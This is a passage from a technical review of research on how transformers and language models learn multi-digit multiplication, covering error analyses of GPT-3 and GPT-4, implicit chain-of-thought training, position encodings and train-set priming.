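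Digit order and model size could also matter. Cho and colleagues' one-layer models with four heads were nearly perfect on long sums only with padding and reversed answers, and without any reversal they lost some accuracy even at the trained lengths. Shintani's models write the highest digit first. Cho and colleagues also constructed a one-layer network by hand that adds numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the size of its vectors. That construction needs d = 23 to add three-digit numbers, and Shintani's one-layer models have d = 16. A different construction might work in a smaller network, but the failure of a simplified variant at this size is weak evidence against position coupling itself. Adding shorter sums, random starting numbers, reversed answers and larger vectors to Shintani's set-up one at a time would show which of them the coupled model needed.

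## Multi-digit multiplication by GPT-3 and GPT-4

Most of the models discussed so far were small and trained from scratch to add. Between January and May 2023, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested the large language models of the day on multiplication and two kinds of puzzle. They concluded that such models match parts of a problem to calculations memorized from training, without necessarily learning a general procedure. The scores are outdated, but the paper is still a good case for examining how much one can infer about a model's method from its wrong answers.

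### The steps in 7 × 49

A computation graph shows every value in a calculation, with arrows from each value to the ones computed from it. The school method for 7 × 49 starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9 and goes as follows.

1. Multiply 7 × 9 = 63, and 7 × 4 = 28.
2. Split 63 into the digit 3 and the carry 6.
3. Add the carry: 28 + 6 = 34.
4. Split 34 into the digit 4 and the carry 3.
5. Join the digits to get 343.

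The depth of the graph is the number of steps in the longest route from an input digit to the answer. Here that route is 9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 4 → 343, so the depth is 5. Width is meant to measure how many values must be held at once, and Dziri and colleagues estimate it from the most common distance between a value and the nearest input digit. In this graph, no more than three values share a distance. They also divide the number of values by the depth to get the average parallelism, which is 11/5 = 2.2 here.

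Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products instead of two, and then the addition of three rows. But the graph describes the school method, so its depth and width measure difficulty only for that method. A model that multiplies in some other way would have a different graph.

### Scores inside and outside the training range

Without worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the largest problems, with up to five digits in each operand. Adding examples that showed only the answers barely helped. Adding examples with every step written out raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but it still fell to zero as the problems grew.

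These scores may slightly understate what the models could do, because Dziri and colleagues sampled each token at random from the most likely candidates that together held 70% of the probability. A model always produced a digit that had more than 70% of the probability, but when no digit had that much, it could produce a wrong one by chance even if the correct digit was the most likely.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on about 1.8 million products. These included nearly every product up to three digits by three or four digits by two. The researchers held out a fifth of the products for validation and testing. GPT-3 became nearly perfect on the trained sizes and failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning on written steps gave the same result. Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, gives scores of 92% to 100% on the trained sizes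 and much lower scores on all the others.

Longer training didn't improve accuracy on larger products either. Dziri and colleagues tried it because some networks begin to generalize long after their training accuracy has levelled off, an effect called grokking. They ran the fine-tuning for 420,000 training steps, or 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, and the version with written steps for 30,000 training steps.

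The good scores are weaker evidence of a general method than they look. If the researchers split the ordered pairs at random, there is a four-in-five chance that the training set included, for example, 582 × 347 when 347 × 582 was held out.

Accuracy falls too steeply outside the trained sizes for independent errors to explain the drop. But this does not show that the model was matching remembered calculations, since accuracy fell just as steeply in small addition models with rules tied to digit positions. Dziri and colleagues checked one other possible cause, the splitting of numbers into multi-digit tokens. They trained GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch on 90 million products of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It still failed on three-digit by three-digit products. The training data included that size, so the model failed to learn the task itself, rather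 than to generalize to longer numbers. By the paper's counts, though, three-digit by three-digit products would make up less than 1% of the training set, and four-digit by four-digit products 89%.

### First and last digits

Dziri and colleagues offer three analyses as evidence about the models' method. One of them predicts which digits of a product a model could get right without doing the whole calculation. It uses relative information gain,

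RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y),

where Y is a digit of the answer, X is some of the input digits, H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if X gives no information about Y and 1 if X determines it.

In 347 × 582 = 201,954, the last digit follows from 7 × 2 = 14, because a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 2 always ends in 4. A model that has memorized this fact can write the 4 without carrying or adding. The operands' last digits fully determine the product's last digit, so their relative information gain for it is 1.000. For the first digit of a three-digit by three-digit product, the operands' first digits have a gain of 0.79. In this example, a number in the 300s times a number in the 500s lies between 150,000 and 240,000, so the first digit must be 1 or 2. The operands' last digits have a gain of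 only 0.10 for the product's tens digit. The middle digits, which some transformers never learn, depend on most of the partial products.

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all showed the predicted pattern. They often got the first and last digits right when the full answer was wrong, and were also good at matching the correct answer's size and number of trailing zeros.

However, relative information gain is a property of multiplication, whatever method a model uses. The school method also starts with 7 × 2 = 14, so a model that used it and made occasional mistakes would also do best on the last digit. Its first digit would often be right as well, since a mistake in a middle column seldom changes the top one. Correct first and last digits are therefore consistent with a shortcut but don't show that the model used one.

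Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems to answer immediately. Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. A carry that is off by one would change the parity, so simple carry mistakes can't explain this. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, as expected from faulty carries.

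This pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. So language models don't all seem to fail at multiplication in the same way, and GPT-3's errors may not show how other models fail.

### Sub-calculations in the training data

The central evidence for pattern matching comes from Dziri and colleagues' count of how often each sub-calculation in a graph occurred in the training data. A sub-calculation is a value together with everything that led to it. The steps of 7 × 49, for example, also occur in 7 × 249. Sub-calculations from problems the model got right appeared considerably more often in the training data than those from problems it got wrong. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

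One problem is that the paper describes the count as covering the calculations needed to solve a problem, but formally defines it using the graph that the *model* produced. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 53, neither that step nor anything computed from it can match the training data, which contain only correct working. Wrong answers would therefore have lower counts under the formal definition, whatever method the model used.

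Even with the correct graph, frequent sub-calculations tend to be easy. Every training problem that contains 4738 × 6 also contains the steps of 38 × 6, so the shorter calculation is at least as common. Dziri and colleagues compared sub-calculations of equal depth, which partly controls for this, but the full products could still differ in length and in the number of carries.

The number of steps predicts accuracy fairly well by itself. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) define the load of a product as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and that of 47 × 60 is 4 × 3 = 12. In tests of Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models, load alone accounted for more than half of the variation in accuracy. This doesn't rule out an effect of how often numbers appear in the training data, because round numbers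 such as 60, which lower the load, are probably also more common in text.

Researchers could separate the two by training copies of a model on equally large data sets, with certain sub-calculations more common in one of them, and comparing the copies' accuracy on problems with the same length and number of carries. Shintani's matched controls did something similar for addition. *Faith and Fate* has no such experiment, and Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from written steps is only correlational because they lacked access to the models' activations.

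It's also unclear what counts as matching. A program that stores the hundred one-digit products, such as 7 × 9, and combines them by the column rules would match small pieces and still multiply numbers of any length. The claim must be that models match *larger* pieces, or join them unreliably. Gallagher, who is sympathetic to the paper, objects that it never specifies what kind of approximate matching it means. He adds that Abacus embeddings greatly improved addition on long numbers, which is surprising if matching is a general limitation of transformers.

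### Local, propagated and restored errors

The last of the three analyses classifies the mistakes in written working. If a model working on 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 53, it has made a local error, because it got the step wrong from correct inputs. If it then carries 5 and writes 28 + 5 = 33, it has made a propagation error, because it added correctly but used the wrong carry. If it instead writes 28 + 5 = 34, it has made what the paper calls a restoration error, because 34 is the correct value but doesn't follow from the working.

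Dziri and colleagues applied this analysis to GPT-4 with worked examples and to the fine-tuned GPT-3. Nearly all values in the early layers of the graph were fully correct, but the share of fully correct values fell towards zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models can do single steps but fail to plan and combine them.

Occasional slips would produce the same result. If each step in a chain goes wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, then at step 30 about 1% of values would contain a new mistake after flawless work (0.02 × 0.98^29), while 44% would have inherited an earlier one (1 − 0.98^29). A model that uses the correct procedure but makes occasional errors would thus have about forty times as many inherited errors as new ones at that step.

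More surprisingly, when the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from training in this case, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed working with at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized frequent products from its original training. That seems unlikely for most of these answers, since there are 810,000 products of this size and most, such as 4,738 × 62, have probably rarely been written down. The model may instead have computed part of the answer separately from the steps it wrote. Either way, the written steps are a poor record of how this model reached its answers. The percentage covers only correct answers, though, and these may have been rare at an untrained size.

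### How errors grow with length

*Faith and Fate* also gives a mathematical argument that errors must build up. Suppose a task consists of n separate parts, the model gets each part wrong with probability ε, the errors are independent, and it always combines the parts correctly. Let c_n be an upper limit on the chance that wrong parts still combine into the right answer. Then

P(wrong answer) > (1 − c_n) × (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

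In multiplication, each part is one row, which is the first operand times one digit of the second. If c_n is negligible and each row is wrong 5% of the time, the answer is wrong about 14% of the time with three rows and 64% with twenty.

For a first operand of m digits and a second of n digits, the paper sets c_n to 10^m × 0.1^n. For a three-digit by three-digit product, c_n is 1 and the right-hand side of the bound is zero, so the bound places no limit on accuracy. The true chance that errors cancel by luck is surely much smaller, but the theorem concerns second operands that grow without limit, not the sizes in the experiments.

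A second result covers tasks that repeat one step, such as working along a row and passing on the carry. As the number of steps grows, the upper limit on accuracy approaches c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate and c is the largest chance of getting back to the right value after a mistake. With an error rate of 1%, this limit is 9% if the recovery rate is 0.1% and 91% if it is 10%. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is much rarer than error, which is reasonable if a model can recover only by luck, but not if it checks its work.

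Arbuzov and colleagues name this paper among the sources of the view they criticize. They reject the assumption that errors are independent, and they point out that models often correct themselves partway through an answer and that a majority vote over several attempts can remove many mistakes. They describe their own account as a synthesis of other studies and fitted no curves. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still derives a decline in accuracy with length, by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. In multiplication, that assumption suits the digits of the final answer, which a model can't revise, much better than the working before it.

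The theorems apply to anything that makes errors at a constant rate, including a person multiplying by hand, so they provide no evidence that transformers match patterns. Compounding errors are a rival explanation for the falling scores.

If GPT-4's 59% accuracy on three-digit by three-digit multiplication, which has nine partial products, came from independent slips at a constant rate, the model should score roughly 0.59^(25/9) ≈ 23% on five-digit by five-digit multiplication, which has twenty-five. Its measured accuracy was close to zero, so the simplest version of the slip account is wrong. The results could still fit either matching or a version in which slips become more frequent as columns get longer, so they don't distinguish between the two.

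### Accuracy without tools since 2025

Newer models do far better if they can write at length. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, told models not to use calculators and gave them numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 got 97.8% of the products exactly right with maximum reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42.2% and 20.6%, respectively. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers could not rule out hidden tool use by the companies' systems.

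Models that answer immediately still multiply poorly in 2026. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, although it is much smaller than GPT-4. Balter and colleagues found that accuracy often approached zero at loads above 100. A five-digit by five-digit product without zeros has a load of exactly 100.

GPT-5's best score, if it involved no tools, contradicts the paper's broader suggestion that transformers of this kind may be inherently unable to do long calculations. Kreitner and colleagues report that models wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation. If every token mattered and no mistake could be corrected, 97.8% accuracy over 5,000 tokens would require an error rate of about one in 225,000 tokens. Either the steps have become extremely reliable or the models recover from their mistakes. If they recover, an assumption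 of the theorem about repeated steps no longer holds.

GPT-5's success doesn't show why GPT-3 failed. GPT-3 may well have relied on remembered pieces of calculations, but the experiments are also compatible with a procedure that worked only at the sizes it was trained on. If GPT-5 used the same weights in both settings, its higher score with more reasoning means that it has a method for multiplication, and its failures with minimal reasoning mean only that it can't carry the method out in the few steps available before it has to answer.

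## Four-digit multiplication learned with and without intermediate steps

Dziri and colleagues could not look inside GPT-3, so its wrong products had more than one possible explanation. Bai and colleagues trained two networks of the same size, both small enough to examine internally, to multiply four-digit numbers. The network trained with intermediate steps got every test product right, while the one trained without them hardly ever got a product right.

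### A failure at the trained length

Both networks have two layers with four attention heads each and started from random weights. They trained on the same 80,800 products, with the digits of every number reversed. All operands have four digits in training and in testing, so the test contains no new lengths or positions. The network that trained only on questions and answers still got fewer than 1% of the test products right. Extending its training from 13 passes through the data to 60 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

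Accuracy on the training products was also only about 1%, so the network failed to fit its examples, rather than memorizing them and failing only on new ones. A separate rule for each position would have been enough for this test, so the explanations for failures on longer sums don't apply here.

The network did learn some of the digits. For each digit of the answer, the table shows the number of partial products in its column and the number that can affect it through carries.

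| Answer digit | c_0 | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 | c_4 | c_5 | c_6 | c_7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial products in its column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Partial products that can affect it | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| When the network learned it | early | early | later | never | never | never | never | early |

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependencies, meaning that a middle digit depends on many operand digits scattered along the input. The number of partial products can't fully explain the difficulty, because the leading digit, c_7, depends on all sixteen and the network learned it early. A rough estimate usually gives c_7, as with GPT-3's first digits. Rounding 4,738 × 6,291 to 4,700 × 6,300 gives 29,610,000, and the true product is 29,806,758, so the estimate gets the first two digits right and the third wrong. Such an estimate isn't precise enough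 to give the middle digits, and they depend on more products than the lowest digits do.

Learning the outer digits first is not itself a sign of failure. *Shattered Compositionality* found that transformers learn from both ends at once when multiplying a fifty-digit number by a single digit, and networks that end up multiplying well also tend to learn the outer digits before the middle ones.

Bai and colleagues report that the failed network got about 81% of individual digits right, which is puzzling. If it had learned four of the eight digits and guessed the middle four at random, its accuracy would be 55%. To reach 81%, it would have to get the middle digits right 62% of the time on average, and if the errors were independent, it would then get about 15% of whole answers right. Perhaps the 81% also counts easier symbols, such as separators.

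### Written steps removed a few at a time

The successful network learned by implicit chain of thought. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, and it becomes implicit when the model no longer writes them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, training one network to predict the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simpler method, which Bai and colleagues used.

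For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the steps 48 + 360 and then the answer 408, with the digits of every number reversed, so the steps read "84+063". The researchers then delete the 8 from the start of the steps in the training examples and continue training. Next they delete the 4, then the plus sign, and so on. After six deletions, only the question and the answer remain.

Bai and colleagues deleted eight tokens of the intermediate steps from the training examples after each pass through the data. After 13 passes, their two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps. Memorization can't explain this, since the training set held only about one in a thousand of the 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

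Deng and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that written steps can help a model learn how to break up a task and can also give it working space while it answers. This network has no such space at test time, so two layers provide enough computation for a four-digit product. The failed network was therefore deep enough, but it had not been taught how to break up the task.

The method also works on longer numbers, but not reliably. Deng and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with 0% when it was trained on answers alone. On eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed some of its written steps. Each deletion disturbs the training. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy collapsed and never fully recovered when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, or deleted from the end of the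 steps instead of the beginning. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random seed, but one learned the task and the other failed.

### Digit pairs and running sums inside the network

To see what training on steps had produced, Bai and colleagues first changed one operand digit at a time and measured how much the score for each answer digit moved. The middle answer digits in the successful network responded to the operand digits they depend on, but some of these responses were missing in the failed network.

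They then used linear probes to test whether each network's internal state contained the running sum s_k + r_(k−1), the column total plus the incoming carry. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the state by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights fitted to bring the total as close as possible to the running sum. Probes on the second layer recovered the running sums for c_2 to c_6 much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

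The attention patterns suggest how the successful network collects the values used to compute a digit. The digit c_2, for example, depends on the products a_2·b_0, a_1·b_1 and a_0·b_2 and the carry from the lower-order columns.

1. While the network reads the second operand and writes the first answer digits, each head in the first layer attends to just two digits. At the position of b_2, for example, one head attends to a_1 and b_1 and another to a_0 and b_2.
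2. The network stores the result at that position. Other positions hold other pairs.
3. When it is about to write c_2, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the right pairs.

The network thus stores the partial products across earlier tokens and retrieves them later, a few at a time. Bai and colleagues describe this as a tree, and they can draw a similar one for every answer digit. But attention maps show only which digits a head brings together. The head outputs a weighted sum of one vector for each digit, so a later part of the network has to compute the digits' product from that sum.

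The successful network also represents a digit n largely by its position on a circle, using cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10). It adds a second circle that goes round twice as fast and a term (−1)^n that separates even digits from odd ones. These are Fourier components, and they suit column arithmetic because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle. Together with a constant, they account for 84% of the variation in the digits' input vectors and 99% in the final internal states, measured by the median fit. They would account for about 56% of the variation in random numbers. Bai and colleagues report a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but this is not further evidence, because the full set has ten components and can fit any ten values.

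The failed network lacked an accurate running sum, the stored pairs, and some of the links between distant digits. Its final states also showed no visible Fourier pattern. Some of this could be a result of the failure rather than its cause, since there is no reason to expect a network that can't compute c_4 to encode it in a regular pattern in its last layer.

### The running sum as a training target

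If the missing running sum is what holds the network back, teaching it the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to two heads in the second layer and trained the network to minimize

L = L_answer + λ·L_sum,

where L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the answer digits, L_sum is the mean squared error of the readouts' estimates of the running sum, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The network never saw any written steps. On 12 × 34, for example, it would learn to write 8, 0 and 4 while its readouts learned to give 8, 10 and 4.

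This two-layer network reached 99% accuracy, which the paper's introduction describes as perfect. It learned c_0, c_1 and c_7 early, then c_2, c_3, c_4 and c_6, and finally c_5. Its attention formed a similar tree, but one head also attended to all the necessary digits at once, so the two successful networks work slightly differently.

The architecture can therefore represent a method for four-digit multiplication that ordinary training on these data did not find. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum, a set of weights that no small change improves. But training that was only on a very long plateau would look much the same after 60 passes through the data.

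It is less certain that long-range dependencies are the specific obstacle. The extra loss gives the network an intermediate result for every answer digit, and the last digit of that result is the answer digit, so almost any help of this kind might have worked. Training one copy of the network to predict only the column total s_k, and another to predict only the carry, would show which part of the running sum the network could not learn without help.

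### Learning the product from answers alone

The failure also depends on the training data. Bai and colleagues cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95% on four-digit products, as evidence that size doesn't solve the problem. But its accuracy was far above the 1% in the failed case, and it trained on 50 million examples arranged from easy to hard, according to Deng, Prasad and colleagues.

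Their own baselines also show that a 12-layer model can score much higher than 1% without intermediate steps. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 808,000 four-digit products without steps, ten times as many as Bai and colleagues used. The small model, with 12 layers, scored 29%, the medium one 76%, and the large one 34%, so adding layers had no steady effect. These models had already trained on ordinary text, which may have helped.

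Easier examples help far more. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small from random weights on 300,000 products of one- to five-digit numbers, without intermediate steps. On products of two four-digit numbers, it scored 8% with numbers in their usual form, 28% with the answer's digits reversed, 73% with zero-padding, and 100% with both changes. Only about 12,000 of the training products can have had two four-digit operands, far fewer than Bai and colleagues used, although the network went through the data 300 times. With training on numbers of up to 15 digits, the same method was nearly perfect up to 12 digits and scored 84% on products of two 15-digit numbers.

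Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, studied what a transformer needs to multiply five-digit numbers. A one-layer network with reversed answers got 99.3% of products right when only one digit of the second operand could differ from zero, 8.1% with two such digits, and 0.4% with three. It could multiply by a single digit but could not add up several overlapping rows. A deeper network with reversed answers got 8.7% of full five-digit products right, and 99.9% when the training data also included more examples with a single non-zero digit in the second operand. With those added examples, accuracy rose from 33.6% with two layers to 97.4% with four.

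These results fit the account of Bai and colleagues fairly well. In 4738 × 0006, each middle digit of the answer depends on one partial product and a carry, so the network can learn something useful about the middle digits before it has to add several products to get them. The random four-digit operands that Bai and colleagues used rarely included such cases. But the results count against a general claim that transformers can't learn multiplication from answers alone.

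Spaces between digits can affect how well a network learns to multiply. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks on a million four-digit products, with the highest digit first and no written steps. With a space token between digits, three runs scored 89%, 80% and 78%. The only run without spaces scored 1%. The researchers suggest that the space before an answer digit gives the network a place to work out that digit without also representing the previous one. The spaces also add computation and change the distances between digits, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

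Satariyan and colleagues also copied the internal state at the space before an answer digit from one problem into another with the same or nearly the same column total but a different incoming carry. When they copied the state for c_3 after the fifth of the six layers, the network wrote the digit implied by the copied carry in 84% of cases. For c_4 the figure was only 15%, apparently because that carry was still stored at a neighbouring position. The state may hold the carry alone or the whole running sum, and the experiment can't distinguish them because the column totals were matched. Either way, the network uses this information to choose its answer, which a probe alone can't establish.

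### One line of digits or a grid

In a March 2026 reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) rejected the diagnosis of long-range dependency, arguing that the dependency is an artefact of writing the digits in one line and processing them with a transformer. When long multiplication is done on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

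Wei multiplies binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid where the cell in row i and column j starts with a_i·b_j. At each step, every value outside column 0 moves one column closer to it and one row up in place value. Column 0 adds the values that arrive and passes its carries to the next row. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, columns 0 and 1 both start as 1, 1, 0, 0, with the units first. Column 0 then becomes 1, 2, 1, 0, then 1, 0, 2, 0, and finally 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9.

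A cellular automaton, which applies one local rule to every cell repeatedly, can multiply this way. Wei trained one with 321 parameters on numbers of two to six bits. It was right on every problem tested at lengths up to 4,096 bits (about 1,233 decimal digits), with 50 problems at each of the longer lengths. It needs about n + 2 steps for n-bit numbers. The layout helps because partial products reach column 0 one at a time, so a cell never holds more than 3, however long the numbers are. In the usual column rule, the totals grow with the operands.

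This shows that multiplication doesn't require any single step of computation to combine distant digits. The answer still depends on distant digits in any layout. For example, 3,333 × 3,000 is 9,999,000 and 3,334 × 3,000 is 10,002,000, so changing a units digit can change the eighth digit from the right in the product. On the grid, that influence travels one cell at a time over many steps. Wei does not count this as long-range dependency, comparing it to light that takes eight minutes to arrive from the Sun. Bai and colleagues' network has only two layers to combine the same information.

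The small parameter count is also less impressive than it sounds, because the grid already contains every partial product in its proper place and the automaton has to learn only how to move values, add them and carry. It was also trained on the correct next state of the grid from all stages of the calculation, which is more detailed supervision than the running-sum loss provides. The experiments cover only binary numbers. Wei expects decimal numbers to need a more elaborate encoding but the same local steps.

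Three small transformers with 6,625 parameters each learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but all of them failed on larger grids when they had to repeat it. Wei accepts that the layout is not enough for transformers and argues that layout and architecture have to match. But this is a failure of length generalization, whereas Bai and colleagues were explaining a failure at the trained length, and Wei grants that transformers have the capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length. Shen and colleagues provide better evidence against blaming the single-line layout for the failure at the trained length, because their network learned four-digit products perfectly from digits in one line.

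For longer numbers, theory partly supports Wei's emphasis on repeated steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) considers idealized transformers in which each head attends to a single token. The number of intermediate steps these transformers must write to multiply n-digit numbers grows at least in proportion to n, regardless of how they encode position. Addition has no such requirement. The proof doesn't cover ordinary attention, which can in principle express multiplication without written steps, and it doesn't rule out multiplying four-digit numbers without them.

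## Multiplying numbers longer than those in training

Relative position codes extended the addition models of Jelassi and colleagues from five digits to fifteen but barely helped with multiplication. The researchers trained universal transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three, then tested them with longer first operands. When the second operand had three digits, accuracy was about 99% or better for five-digit first operands and zero for six-digit ones, with every position code they tried. When the second operand had one or two digits, models with relative codes got 9% to 17% of the six-digit problems right and none of the seven-digit ones.

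This failure occurs when the answer has to grow along with the operands, and long operands alone are not enough to cause it. Similar models that used relative position encoding over keys and queries, and were trained to give only the last three digits of a product, still scored 82.6% with twenty-digit numbers and 55.1% with thirty-digit ones. Those three digits depend on only six partial products, however long the operands are.

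### Fifty long numbers among five thousand

Jelassi and colleagues then added a few long products to the training data, a method they call train set priming. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples had a 35-digit first operand, the model became almost perfect at both 5 × 3-digit and 35 × 3-digit products. Fine-tuning a model on long products after it had learned the short ones took 1,000 long examples, and the model could no longer do the short products afterward.

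The number of long examples needed grows slowly with the size of the training set. To reach 90% accuracy at 35 digits, the model needed about 30 long examples in a training set of 1,000, 70 in 10,000 and 100 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the set required roughly 35 more long examples, while the share required fell from 3% to 0.1%. With fewer than 25 long examples in the usual set of 5,000, the model did not learn the long products at all.

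The model trained on more long products than these counts suggest. Each "example" is a first operand, and according to the paper's description of training, the program draws a new second operand each time the example is used. The model needed about 1,500 passes through the data to learn the 35-digit products, so each long number appeared about 1,500 times, with multipliers drawn from fewer than 1,000 possibilities. That gives roughly 39,000 different long products, but they use only 50 of the 9 × 10^34 possible long operands.

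### Whether priming teaches a method or releases one

A model primed with 35-digit numbers learned to multiply numbers of that length and no other new length, and a model primed with even lengths learned only even lengths. Getting above 95% accuracy at every length from 6 to 35 required 500 priming examples spread over all of those lengths. These results count against the idea that the short products had already taught the model a general method and the long examples only brought it out, because 35-digit examples should then have helped with 20-digit numbers too. Fine-tuning also counts against this idea, because a fine-tuned model starts with everything the short products taught it and still needs 1,000 long examples.

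But the model can't have learned the whole method from the long examples either. In a 35 × 3-digit product, a middle column multiplies three digits of the first operand by the three digits of the second. Those three digits of the first operand have 1,000 possible combinations, and 50 long numbers contain at most 50 of them for any one column. A model that learned a separate table for each column from the long numbers alone would have no entry for at least 95% of cases.

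Fifty numbers are enough, however, to put nearly every digit in nearly every slot. There are 350 combinations of slot and digit, and on average about two of them would be missing from 50 random numbers, compared with about 25 from 25 numbers. It seems most likely to me that the short products teach the digit arithmetic and the long ones teach where the digits are at a particular length. This would explain why so few examples are enough and why they help so little at other lengths. (There is some sharing between lengths, since a mixture of 34- and 35-digit numbers worked better than 35-digit numbers alone.)

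The learning curves suggest that priming also changes how the model learns the short products. Without priming, the model learned the digits of the answer one at a time over about 1,000 passes through the training data, but with priming it learned several at once. The long examples therefore probably do more than extend a method the model has already learned.

One could test this account by priming the model with long numbers that contain only the digits 0 to 4. If the model could then multiply 35-digit numbers containing 7s and 8s, it must have learned the arithmetic for those digits from the short products.

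### Matching position numbers and mismatched pairs

Position coupling gives the same position number to digits with the same place value. This matches the two operand digits added in each column of an addition problem, but it pairs the wrong digits for multiplication. In 653 × 49 = 31,997, the 5 and the 4 share the position number for tens, but 5 × 4 belongs in the hundreds column. The tens column uses 5 × 9 and 3 × 4.

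The product a_i·b_j belongs in column i + j, so the network has to find pairs whose position numbers add up to the column's number. Random starting numbers make this harder. If the units have number 58, then a_1 and b_2 have numbers 59 and 60, and their product belongs in the column numbered 61. To get 61 from 59 and 60, the network needs the starting number, because 59 + 60 − 58 = 61.

Cho and colleagues nevertheless got coupled positions to work for products with a two-digit second operand. They trained on first operands of up to 40 digits, with reversed and padded answers, and models with two or more layers could handle first operands of 100 digits or more. A one-layer model failed even on its training data, which fits Qiu and colleagues' earlier finding that one layer could multiply by a one-digit number but not by a two-digit one. Cho and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network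 by hand for this task. By their formula, vectors of 76 numbers are enough for a 100-digit first operand.

Multiplying by a two-digit number resembles addition in that the work for each answer digit stays the same size however long the first operand is. Column k contains only a_k·b_0 and a_(k−1)·b_1, plus the carry. In addition, the model can work out the carry from the last digit it wrote and the operand digits behind it. Here the carry can be as large as 17, so one written digit isn't always enough, but two are. For each answer digit, the model therefore needs four digits of the first operand, both digits of the second and two digits of its own answer, whether the first operand has 40 digits or 100.

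When both operands get longer, more partial products fall in the middle columns. McLeish and colleagues trained looped transformers with Abacus embeddings, which also number digits by place value, to multiply two numbers of up to 15 digits each. The models applied four layers four times and used eight times as much compute as the addition models. They were almost perfect at the trained lengths without writing out intermediate steps. Models that used FIRE instead of Abacus were less accurate on the largest products in the training range.

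According to *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, the multiplication accuracy grid from McLeish and colleagues shows close to zero accuracy outside the trained lengths, although they list multiplication among the tasks on which they show length generalization. A shortage of trained position codes is an unlikely cause. With McLeish and colleagues' default random starts, training would have covered codes up to 129, and a product of two 16-digit numbers uses only the first 32.

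Multiplying two 16-digit numbers produces a column with sixteen partial products, one more than any column in training, and combines digits that no training example combined. Longer columns are therefore a plausible cause of the failure, but they can't fully explain it if the near-zero accuracy extends to 16-digit numbers times one-digit numbers, where every column has at most one partial product.

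### Written rows and running sums

A scratchpad can keep the work for each digit small even when both operands grow. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* uses one with two stages. For 37 × 925, the model writes

37*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243

with every number after the first equals sign reversed and padded with zeros. It works as follows.

1. The model multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the units: 37 × 5 = 185, 37 × 2 = 74 and 37 × 9 = 333. These are the three rows of the school method.
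2. It adds the rows one at a time, moving each row one place further to the left. The running sums are 185, then 185 + 740 = 925, then 925 + 33,300 = 34,225, which is the answer.

The model uses three sets of position numbers to find the tokens it needs. The first links each digit of a row to the digit of 37 in the same place. The second links each row to the digit of 925 used to compute it and to the running sum that includes that row. The third gives each digit's place value in the final sum, so the 4 in 74 counts as a tens digit because its row is shifted one place to the left. To produce each new digit, the model needs only a few earlier tokens, however long the operands are.

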